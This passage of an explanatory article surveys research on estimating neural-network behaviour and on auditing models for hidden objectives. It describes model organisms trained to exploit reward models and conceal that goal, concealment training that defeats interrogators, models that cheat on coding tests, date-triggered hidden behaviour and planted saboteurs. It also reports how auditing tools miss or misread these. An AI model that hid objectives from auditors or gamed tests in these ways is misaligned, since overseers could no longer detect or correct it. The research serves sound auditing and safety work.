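The next network ARC studied has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. Even for a network this small, analysing every region separately would be a poor way to explain it, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to handle similar regions together. Their estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling, and they think they "more-or-less" fully understand the network. They also built an improved version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

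The third network has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC found that neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two neurons' old values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum.

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
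| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Other neurons use this pair to find the largest number while leaving out one recent number. Neuron 6 leaves out the second-to-last number, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-to-last. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. ARC extended the idea and hand-built a 22-neuron network that is 99% accurate.

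That would be a good explanation by most standards in this field, but it covers only five of the 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have many strong connections. The researchers also couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in their hand-built network. Their descriptions are approximate, and the errors are larger for more complex neurons. As a result, they can't deduce that the figure is 95.3% rather than 90% or 99%.

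ARC challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling. A single estimate could be close by luck, so the method has to do well on average over many versions of the network with noise added to the weights. People who took up the challenge have described more of the network. One of them fitted four neurons well with a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. But that formula came from observing activations, while a mechanistic estimate has to deduce such patterns from the weights. No published method appears to have met the challenge by early December 2026. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (June 2026) still described trained networks as difficult even when they are tiny.

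### Proofs that guarantee an accuracy

One way to deal with approximation errors is to bound each one and prove a minimum accuracy for the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for small transformers that find the largest number in a short list.

The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the mechanism, but the proof quickly becomes too long as the lists grow. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and each extra number multiplies that by 64. A compact proof instead uses the fact that these networks attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. If we can show from the weights that the attention and the copying are strong enough, one argument covers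 many lists at once. The guarantee is usually weaker, because the proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies and tested how well they transferred across 151 random seeds and four list lengths. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. This makes proofs an attractive test of explanations, because a wrong explanation can't yield a valid proof of a false figure, and a vague one will yield a long proof or a weak bound.

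The main obstacle researchers found to proving how a network behaves is that small, unstructured errors add up. Suppose the part of a network we understand favours the right answer by 3, and ten parts we don't understand each shift the result by between −0.5 and 0.5. A proof has to allow for a total shift of −5, so it can't guarantee the right answer. But if the shifts are independent and spread evenly over that range, they add up to less than −3 only about once in 3,600 cases. A mechanistic estimate can use that assumption to give a far more realistic figure, but it will be wrong if the shifts are correlated.

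### Carrying averages through a random network

In May 2026, ARC published a method that estimates a network's average output by tracking how its activations vary together. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights and normally distributed inputs.

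A calculation with three switches shows why joint variation matters. Each switch is on half the time, independently of the others. One unit is on when switches 1 and 2 are both on, another is on when switches 2 and 3 are both on, and the output is 1 when both units are on. Each unit is on a quarter of the time, so if we track only averages, we estimate the average output as 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The correct average is 1/8, because the output is 1 only when all three switches are on. The estimate is too low because it ignores that both units depend on switch 2.

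For any two quantities X and Y,

average of XY = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance of X and Y

Here the covariance is 1/16, and adding it gives 1/8. Averages and covariances are the first two orders of a series of statistics called cumulants. Third-order cumulants describe how three quantities vary together beyond what pairs of them can explain, and higher orders do the same for larger groups. In a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third order upwards are zero, so these cumulants measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution.

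Cumulant propagation carries these statistics through the network without running it on any input:

1. Start with the inputs, which have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no covariance with one another.
2. Apply a layer's weights. Given the cumulants before this step, a simple formula gives the ones after it.
3. Apply ReLU. This step needs an approximation, so the method replaces ReLU with a series of polynomials and keeps only the most important terms.
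4. Repeat for each layer and report the average of each output.

Tracking higher-order cumulants makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough, but the resources needed rise steeply. A layer with 256 neurons has 256³, or about 17 million, combinations of three neurons. Wu and colleagues found a way to compress the third-order cumulants into about 256², or 65,536, numbers.

They proved that for networks of width n with a fixed number of layers, reaching a squared error of about ε² takes time proportional to n²/ε² by sampling and n/ε² by their best method, which is therefore faster by a factor of n, apart from constants. The proof requires independent random weights, a polynomial in place of ReLU, and a target squared error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n².

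In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, the improved versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

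The gain was especially large for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's input would exceed 3, and compared their method with sampling 5,695 random runs, which takes about the same amount of arithmetic. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than 1 in 5,695. The new method had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer, about 1 in 570,000.

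### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd then invited others to improve on this result. Contestants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate the average activations in the last layer within a fixed computing budget. They could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

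In the first phase, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For example, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaced random inputs with a fixed set spread evenly in all directions. This entry scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling on a measure that, according to AIcrowd, also rewards using less computation.

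The networks in the first phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, which is hard for cumulant propagation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's error depends on depth divided by width. That ratio was 1/8 for these networks, compared with 1/64 in their experiments with four hidden layers.

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of the contestants' write-ups, reports that doubling the depth multiplied the error by about 6 for the third-order method and about 17 for the fourth-order one, so tracking more cumulants doesn't stop the error from growing with depth. A team called Puffi cut the last-layer error by 77% compared with ARC's third-order method by compressing the fourth-order information, but the error was still about eight times that of the best evenly spread sampling.

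For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16, which brings the ratio of depth to width back to 1/64. They did this partly to make methods like ARC's more competitive. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), takes 75% of its estimate from a method that tracks covariances and 25% from sampling, and reports a result about 25% better than its baseline. Submissions closed on 17 October, but the organisers don't seem to have publicly announced the winners yet.

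So far, the contest results are evidence against the expectation that methods that avoid sampling would work best in deep random networks. But they don't clearly favour treating the network as a black box, because several of the strongest sampling entries also used the weights or calculated part of the network exactly.

### The case for rare failures

The main reason to look for an alternative to sampling is rare failures, such as the refund model's one-in-a-million address leak. A rare failure can become common when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No test on ordinary inputs from 2026 would show the change in behaviour, but the mechanism would already be in the weights.

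*Competing with sampling* illustrates how much structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with probability one in a million. If we can tell from the network's structure that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. We need about 3 million samples to estimate the three probabilities, instead of about 10¹⁸ to observe the catastrophe.

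The estimate in this example is valid only if the conditions are independent. If the second and third always accompany the first, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A mechanistic estimate is not guaranteed to be right, and a missed connection can make a dangerous model look safe. To trust a very low estimate, we need strong evidence that the explanation includes everything that makes failures occur together.

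### From random networks to trained ones

Cumulant propagation assumes that activations are close to normally distributed and tracks the simplest departures from that. This suits random weights, which rarely produce elaborate patterns. Training can make a few complicated departures important, and a method that drops them could give a badly wrong answer. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) gives this as the reason its results don't yet extend to trained networks.

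In one direct test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable once the weights were no longer random.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the first step is to find a method that works for random networks. The second is to update the explanation of the network each time training changes the weights, so that the estimator can track the right complicated patterns. ARC eventually aims to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure and then train the model to reduce that estimate. But this training would also reward weights that make the estimate too low, so the estimator would have to work well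 even on weights that seem chosen to make it fail.

Language models raise another problem because the random-network result relies on a formula for the inputs, and we have only examples of the real messages sent to a refund model. Wu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with very deep networks and narrow ones.

### Can structure always match sampling?

ARC's more general claim is the matching sampling principle. It conjectures that for every type of network there is an estimator that performs at least as well as sampling, provided it receives a suitable explanation of the weights. The explanation can be at most about as long as the weights. For any number of samples N, the estimator has to

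- take no longer than about N runs of the network,
- have an average squared error of at most V/N, and
- be mechanistic.

Nothing so far prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer. ARC therefore requires the estimator to answer a question chosen at random from a large set. For the refund model, this could be the approval rate for a random combination of product, price and delivery date. There would be too many answers to list, so the explanation would have to describe how the model decides.

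The principle rests on the idea that choosing which cases to check should never be worse than checking them at random. Suppose a circuit with 100 switches outputs 1 in 49% of settings, although a rough analysis predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If only ten switches matter, an estimator given an explanation that identifies them needs to check only their 1,024 settings. If it has time for only 512 of these, it can assume 50% for the rest and still do slightly better than sampling.

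This is a good argument when someone has already found the structure, but the principle is that a good enough explanation always exists. Wu and colleagues point out how bold this is, since it implies that we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. The cases ARC has solved are much simpler. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers several mathematical problems, such as how many solutions a random logical formula has, but none involves learned parameters.

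A stronger version of the conjecture has been disproved. The squared error of sampling falls as V/N, so its sum over N = 1, 2, 3, ... grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the sum of its own squared errors finite, which would make it slightly better than sampling. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified with the proof-checking software Lean.

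The counterexample doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues are only slightly less confident in it. But they had hoped to replace the vague word "mechanistic" with a purely formal property that AI systems could search for, and the counterexample rules out the strongest versions of that hope. Until the word is defined, the principle will be hard to prove or refute, because people can disagree about whether a given method counts as mechanistic.

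In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, considers it very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. But he sees less than a 50% chance that finding the explanation of a behaviour is not much harder than producing the behaviour through training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

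### When nobody can follow the prediction

The explanations ARC has in mind don't have to make sense to people, because an algorithm would use them to make the prediction. An explanation could be as long as the network and just as unreadable. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

An estimate derived from the weights may be enough if we only want to predict behaviour. It depends on how the network works, and we can test it against what the network does. Whether this counts as understanding is partly a question of words, but the difference between prediction and understanding matters for the other aims. From a rate alone, the furniture shop can't tell which messages make its model reveal an address. It could narrow down the cause by getting separate estimates for different kinds of message, but it would need an estimator that handles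 many such questions, as the matching sampling principle requires.

Mistakes are also harder to notice in an explanation that nobody can read. Wu and colleagues could check their estimates against about 17 billion runs of each small network. That many runs of a large language model would take too much computation, so we would have to check the estimator on common events and trust it on rare ones. Their results suggest caution about this, because the method did well on events 100 times too rare for the sampling it was compared with, but lost its advantage over the simpler baselines when events were nearly 10,000 times too rare.

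## Finding a mechanism that was deliberately hidden

An estimator needs a specified quantity, such as how often the refund model approves late requests. An auditor who suspects that someone has planted a mechanism in the model doesn't know which quantity to specify. The mechanism could respond to a phrase, a date, a kind of customer or something nobody has thought of, and ordinary tests may never trigger it. If the model has also learned to conceal the mechanism, asking it won't help.

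The auditor also has to justify a negative answer. We can test a feature's description on new text and compare a predicted rate with the model's later behavior. A negative answer is harder to check, because it could mean either that the model is clean or that the search was poor. One way to test a search is to run it on a model that is known to have something to find. In an auditing game, researchers train a known trait into a model, called a model organism, and ask investigators who don't know the trait to look for it.

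### A model that exploits its graders

Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when people wouldn't want it. Reward models are networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Marks's team trained the model. The team first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. For example, they supposedly give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide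 that it was doing so.

The remaining five let researchers test whether the model had an objective or just 47 separate habits. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. Training made it act more often on both the preferences it had practised and five it had only read about. This is good evidence that the replica learned something more general than a list of habits.

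One of the invented preferences is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit a chatbot's behaviour might come from flaws in its training, which gives the model a reason to hide its secret. Even so, the replica at first confessed readily and cited the Oxford study when asked about its odd style. The researchers then used an automated interrogator to draw out confessions, and trained the model to prefer answers that kept the secret. Confessions fell almost to zero, even when the interrogator had been given the secret.

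Four teams of people searched the original model for its hidden objective. Three found it, and the team that could only chat with the model did not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes on this model depended crucially on access to its training data.

Outside access could still yield some information. Marks's team also got the model to write the user's next message, or to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the first technique revealed information about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. Even at the lower rate, 100 samples have about a 70% chance of containing at least one leak, though an auditor would still have to recognise it. Neither technique worked on the replica after its concealment training.

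The sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) contribution is less clear. Marks's team had trained the SAE on data that included the synthetic documents, so it may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search those documents. Later experiments with AI agents support this suspicion. In 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent won the same game 13% of the time, or 42% when an outer program combined the findings of many parallel runs. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that such agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the synthetic documents and failed with one that wasn't. In their own version of the game, an SAE trained on generic text surfaced a feature for chocolate in recipes but nothing about reward models, and it didn't reliably help.

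The replication provides weak evidence on the other side. A standard SAE, which had not been trained on the synthetic documents, had a feature that was active when the replica acted on several different preferences and when it processed the documents. But the researchers already knew the objective and shortlisted features by their activity on the prompts they had used to train the behaviour. The same feature also responds to chemistry and technology, so an auditor who didn't know the answer might easily have overlooked it. So far, there is better evidence that SAEs helped auditors find the incriminating documents than that they revealed the objective by themselves.

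### Activation oracles

An SAE gives the auditor a list of active features to interpret. An activation oracle instead answers questions about activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by training copies of the models they wanted to read. The researcher's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the procedure adds an activation v from the model under investigation to the residual stream h at each placeholder:

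new stream = h + |h| × v / |v|

The scaling gives v the same length as h. For example, if v has length 50 and h has length 10, v shrinks to a fifth of its length before the addition.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- The activations come from a conversation in which the model had instructions to, say, talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about the model's tone or role.
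- The activations come from a text with a known property, and the oracle answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a film review is positive.
- The activations come from a stretch of text, and the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after it. This needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like.

None of these examples comes from a model with a planted secret. Karvonen and colleagues nevertheless tried an oracle on 20 models that hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Oracles did at least as well as the best outside method on two of three kinds of secret.

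The main problem is that an oracle gives an answer even when it lacks the information to do so. It isn't trained to express uncertainty, so wrong answers are common and are worded as confidently as right ones. The question itself can also supply material for a made-up answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a request to bypass electronic locks, it produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

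An oracle can also answer correctly through text inversion, which Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. The oracle works out the surrounding text from the activations and then answers as any reader of that text could. If it reports that a customer is angry, it may only have recovered the words "I am furious". To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people and then gave the models only a name. Oracles for three open models answered questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" correctly about 14% of the time, up from 5% without oracle training, so they were getting some information that wasn't in the text, but not much.

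Asking the oracle the same question several times helps filter out wrong answers. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question about a secret word and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases passed the filter. Out of 1,000 cases, an auditor would get about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong. Losing those right answers is worthwhile when following up a false lead takes a lot of work. The filter doesn't remove mistakes that the oracle makes every time.

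A "no" from an oracle is especially weak evidence. Oracles based on the Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), one oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. But the gap between its logits for "Yes" and "No" ranked a sycophantic case above an ordinary one about 83% of the time. An auditor who read only the answers would have missed this information.

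### Natural-language autoencoders

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for may not know what to ask either. The natural-language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed needs no question. It resembles an SAE, with a written description in place of the dictionary. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a description. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, and the researchers report the share of the variation in activations that survives the round trip:

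share recovered = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing h̄, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text. The descriptions therefore look sensible from the start, whether or not the later training makes them more accurate.

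*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much the starting summaries matter by training two autoencoders on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one from normal summaries and one from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. Their final scores were almost the same, 0.70 and 0.68, although Claude judged 99.3% of the second one's claims about the text to be wrong. Only 7.6% of the normal one's claims held up, down from 21% before the reconstruction training.

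One likely explanation is that the descriptions usually end by quoting the last token correctly, which may be enough for a good reconstruction. An autoencoder trained on just the final paragraph of each summary still scored 0.67.

This was a small model with limited training data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. About 64% of its claims about a text's general theme were right, as were 24% of its claims about specific details. Yet its reconstruction score was 0.61, lower than either small model's. As with SAEs, a good reconstruction score gives little reason to trust the contents.

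Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found better signs of whether a claim is true. True claims are more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though this difference is too noisy to settle individual cases. They could establish both patterns only for claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text. Auditors mostly want to know about the model's motives, and invented claims about those are much harder to catch.

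The auditing game tests this directly because the motive is known. For Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained an autoencoder on generic text and gave it to an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that couldn't search the training data. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it didn't know about the original experiment. The auditor found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% when it had only other tools. In a typical successful run, it got the audited model to put chocolate in a recipe, read descriptions of the model's activations at points along the answer, and found one that mentioned known reward-model biases.

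The auditor did not have the Oxford documents, and the autoencoder's training text did not include them, so this result is hard to dismiss as a search through data. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned. Some of its descriptions may come from this knowledge instead of the activation it was given. That makes little difference to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it matters to someone who wants to know what a particular activation represents.

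The result also depended on the layer. The results from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network included references to reward models, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way through included only individual biases. The auditor often found the Oxford documents almost immediately when it could search the pretraining data that contained them, and the autoencoder then added nothing. Auditors with access to all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from the later stages and searched there.

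### AuditBench

A tool that works on one hidden objective may fail on another, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours show up often, such as flattering the user, while others are rarer or more subtle, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

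Each behaviour has four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, the researchers trained one model not to confess by having it imitate discreet answers, and the other with a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. A tool's uplift is how much better the investigator did with the tool than without it.

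| Additional tool | Success rate | Uplift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | |
| Continue raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Continue a prewritten start of an answer, with a helper model | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% | −4.6 |
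| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. The five that do are SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which uses the model's final matrix to turn middle-layer activations into words. These five tools helped only on the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They raised average success there from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered success by 3 to 4 points on average. No tool of any kind raised success by more than 2.1 points on the models that combined example conversations with the stronger training.

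Some individual results differ sharply from the averages. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On the easiest version, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the outside tools reached 15 each.

A tool can also produce the right evidence without helping the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the investigator barely used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did. The helper model probably made such a difference because it did this work automatically.

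Some tools misled the investigator. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those. After reading Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them.

In other runs, the investigator had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. An SAE surfaced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

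These results depend on both the tool and the investigator, so a more capable investigator might get more out of an SAE. Conversely, a tool whose output scores well when researchers evaluate it directly may help little in an actual audit. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour and the investigator always submits ten guesses, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

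### Are planted traits a fair test?

Planting a trait usually means training a finished model briefly on a small set of data about one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) showed that this can make the trait unrealistically easy to find. The method runs the original and retrained models on unrelated text and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Steering with the average difference, or decoding it into words, often reveals what the training was about. If the model was trained on false facts about cakes, for example, either technique might produce words about baking. Mixing unrelated examples into the training data made the traces harder to read.

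Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined how much the training recipe matters. They gave models three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven recipes to train each quirk, and adjusted the training so that nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. If a tool found the quirk more easily in one model than another, the strength of the behaviour probably wasn't the reason.

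The tools' success still varied widely between training recipes, and the recipe that made one quirk easiest to find often didn't do the same for another quirk or base model. Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably make quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, easier in two and about as easy in four. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the variation between recipes wasn't just noise.

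Two training methods generally made quirks harder to find. In one, the researchers repeated part of a model's original training with the quirk mixed into the data, which is closer to how a trait might arise naturally. In the other, they trained a student model on the answers of a model that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in students. This may be because students learn the quirk from fairly ordinary answers, without the unnatural style of the original training data. All these models have only about a billion parameters, and their quirks are much simpler than deception.

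The best results also came from comparing each model with a version that lacked the quirk, which an auditor of a commercial model often doesn't have. The furniture shop, for example, may have received its refund model with the planted phrase already in it.

The hardest model organisms are not necessarily the most realistic. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that careless training can damage a model and so distort the test. Two of Szablewski's cake models each showed the quirk about 71% of the time, but one had started repeating itself in ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues propose checking a model organism in several ways.

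| Criterion | What to measure | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour installed | How often the trait appears with its trigger and without it | Often with it, rarely without |
| Capability kept | Scores on knowledge tests and the quality of ordinary chat | The same as the original model |
| Natural outputs | How often a judge can tell the model's written reasoning from the original's | 50%, the same as guessing |
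| Natural activations | The share of words decoded from activation differences that give the trait away | 0% |

They applied these checks to 19 of Szablewski's models. The logit lens revealed the quirk more easily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Damage to a model's general knowledge can therefore make an interpretability tool look worse than it is, and traces of narrow training can make it look better. A low success rate alone doesn't show which of these effects occurred, or whether the model organism is realistic.

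To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues suggest moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

With q = 0.7, a weight that training had changed from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.48. A lower q keeps the model closer to the original but weakens the planted behaviour, so researchers have to look for a value that keeps the model close enough and the behaviour strong enough.

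The criteria clearly improve on checking only that the behaviour is present. But they treat the original model as the standard of what is natural, and nobody knows whether a trait that arises in ordinary training would leave activations and outputs similar to that model's. There is already one sign that success in auditing games may not carry over to naturally occurring behaviours. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that SAEs, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders gave no uplift on such behaviours.

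For now, it makes sense to test a tool on several base models and training recipes, and to report results for each recipe separately. An average over convenient recipes could hide that the tool fails on the recipe whose models are most like the one an auditor has.

### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

Even a tool that does well on realistic model organisms can produce mostly false alarms if hidden traits are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of affected models and wrongly flags 5% of unaffected ones. If we test 10,000 models and 1 in 100 is affected, we should expect it to flag 90 affected models and 495 unaffected ones, so only about 15% of the flagged models would have the trait.

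| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unaffected | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. The detector is still useful because an alarm raises the probability that a model is affected from 1% to about 15%, but an alarm should lead to further investigation rather than a conclusion that the model is affected. As with descriptions of neurons, accuracy depends on the mix of cases. If half of the models were affected, about 95% of the alarms would be correct.

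Suppose we run a second detector on the 585 models, with the same error rates as the first but independent mistakes. It will flag 81 of the affected models and about 25 of the others, so about 77% of the models flagged by both detectors are affected. Independence is a strong assumption, because an activation oracle and an SAE that read the same layer may well make the same mistake. A planted phrase that triggers the hidden behavior when we send it to the model is a different kind of evidence.

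When the detector finds nothing, the probability that the model is affected falls from 1% to about 0.1%. That estimate relies on the 90% detection rate, which was measured on traits that someone planted. If the detector catches only 20% of the traits that matter in practice, a clean result lowers the probability from 1% to just 0.8% or so. The 1% is also an assumption, because nobody knows how common hidden traits are.

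A report of a clean audit should therefore include how often the same audit finds traits known to be present. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit procedure in this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

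The sample was small, with only three saboteurs and two harmless models. An audit that catches only half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight, and an audit with a 50% false alarm rate would clear both harmless models one time in four. The saboteurs also had not been trained in concealment. The result supports the claim that an audit like this would probably detect open sabotage, but it is little evidence about a model that hides its intentions.

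Auditors can also miss things by looking in the wrong place. A natural-language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so running it on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response, looking for signs that the model suspected a test. They detected this suspicion less often than the model openly stated it. Auditors should therefore report which inputs, layers and tokens they examined, and limit their claims to those.

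Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours provably can't be found efficiently. A clean audit therefore can't completely rule out a planted behaviour if the supplier had the skill and motive to hide one, so a buyer also needs evidence about who trained the model and how. Traits that arise in ordinary training aren't necessarily as hard to find, because that training isn't designed to make them undetectable. They may still be hard to find, especially if developers trained the model until their detector stopped flagging it.

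## Checking answers when the true cause is unknown

An auditing game ends when the researchers reveal the trait they planted. When a chatbot already in use gives a strange answer, there is no planted trait to reveal, but we can still check what an explanation predicts. If the refund model approved a late request because the customer mentioned a wedding, removing the wedding from the message should lead to a refusal. Such predictions are easy to test when the supposed cause is in the prompt, but much harder when it is a state of the model, such as an internal representation that it is being tested.

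### Predicting what an edit will do

CHIVE, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in August 2026, finds odd behaviours and tests explanations of them automatically:

1. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. An AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out an unexpected behaviour.
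3. The agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses each time and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate AI judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than "max" and then adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for example giving it as 2 to 9. The agent then renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't affect the calculation, and the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma seems to have inferred the range from the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

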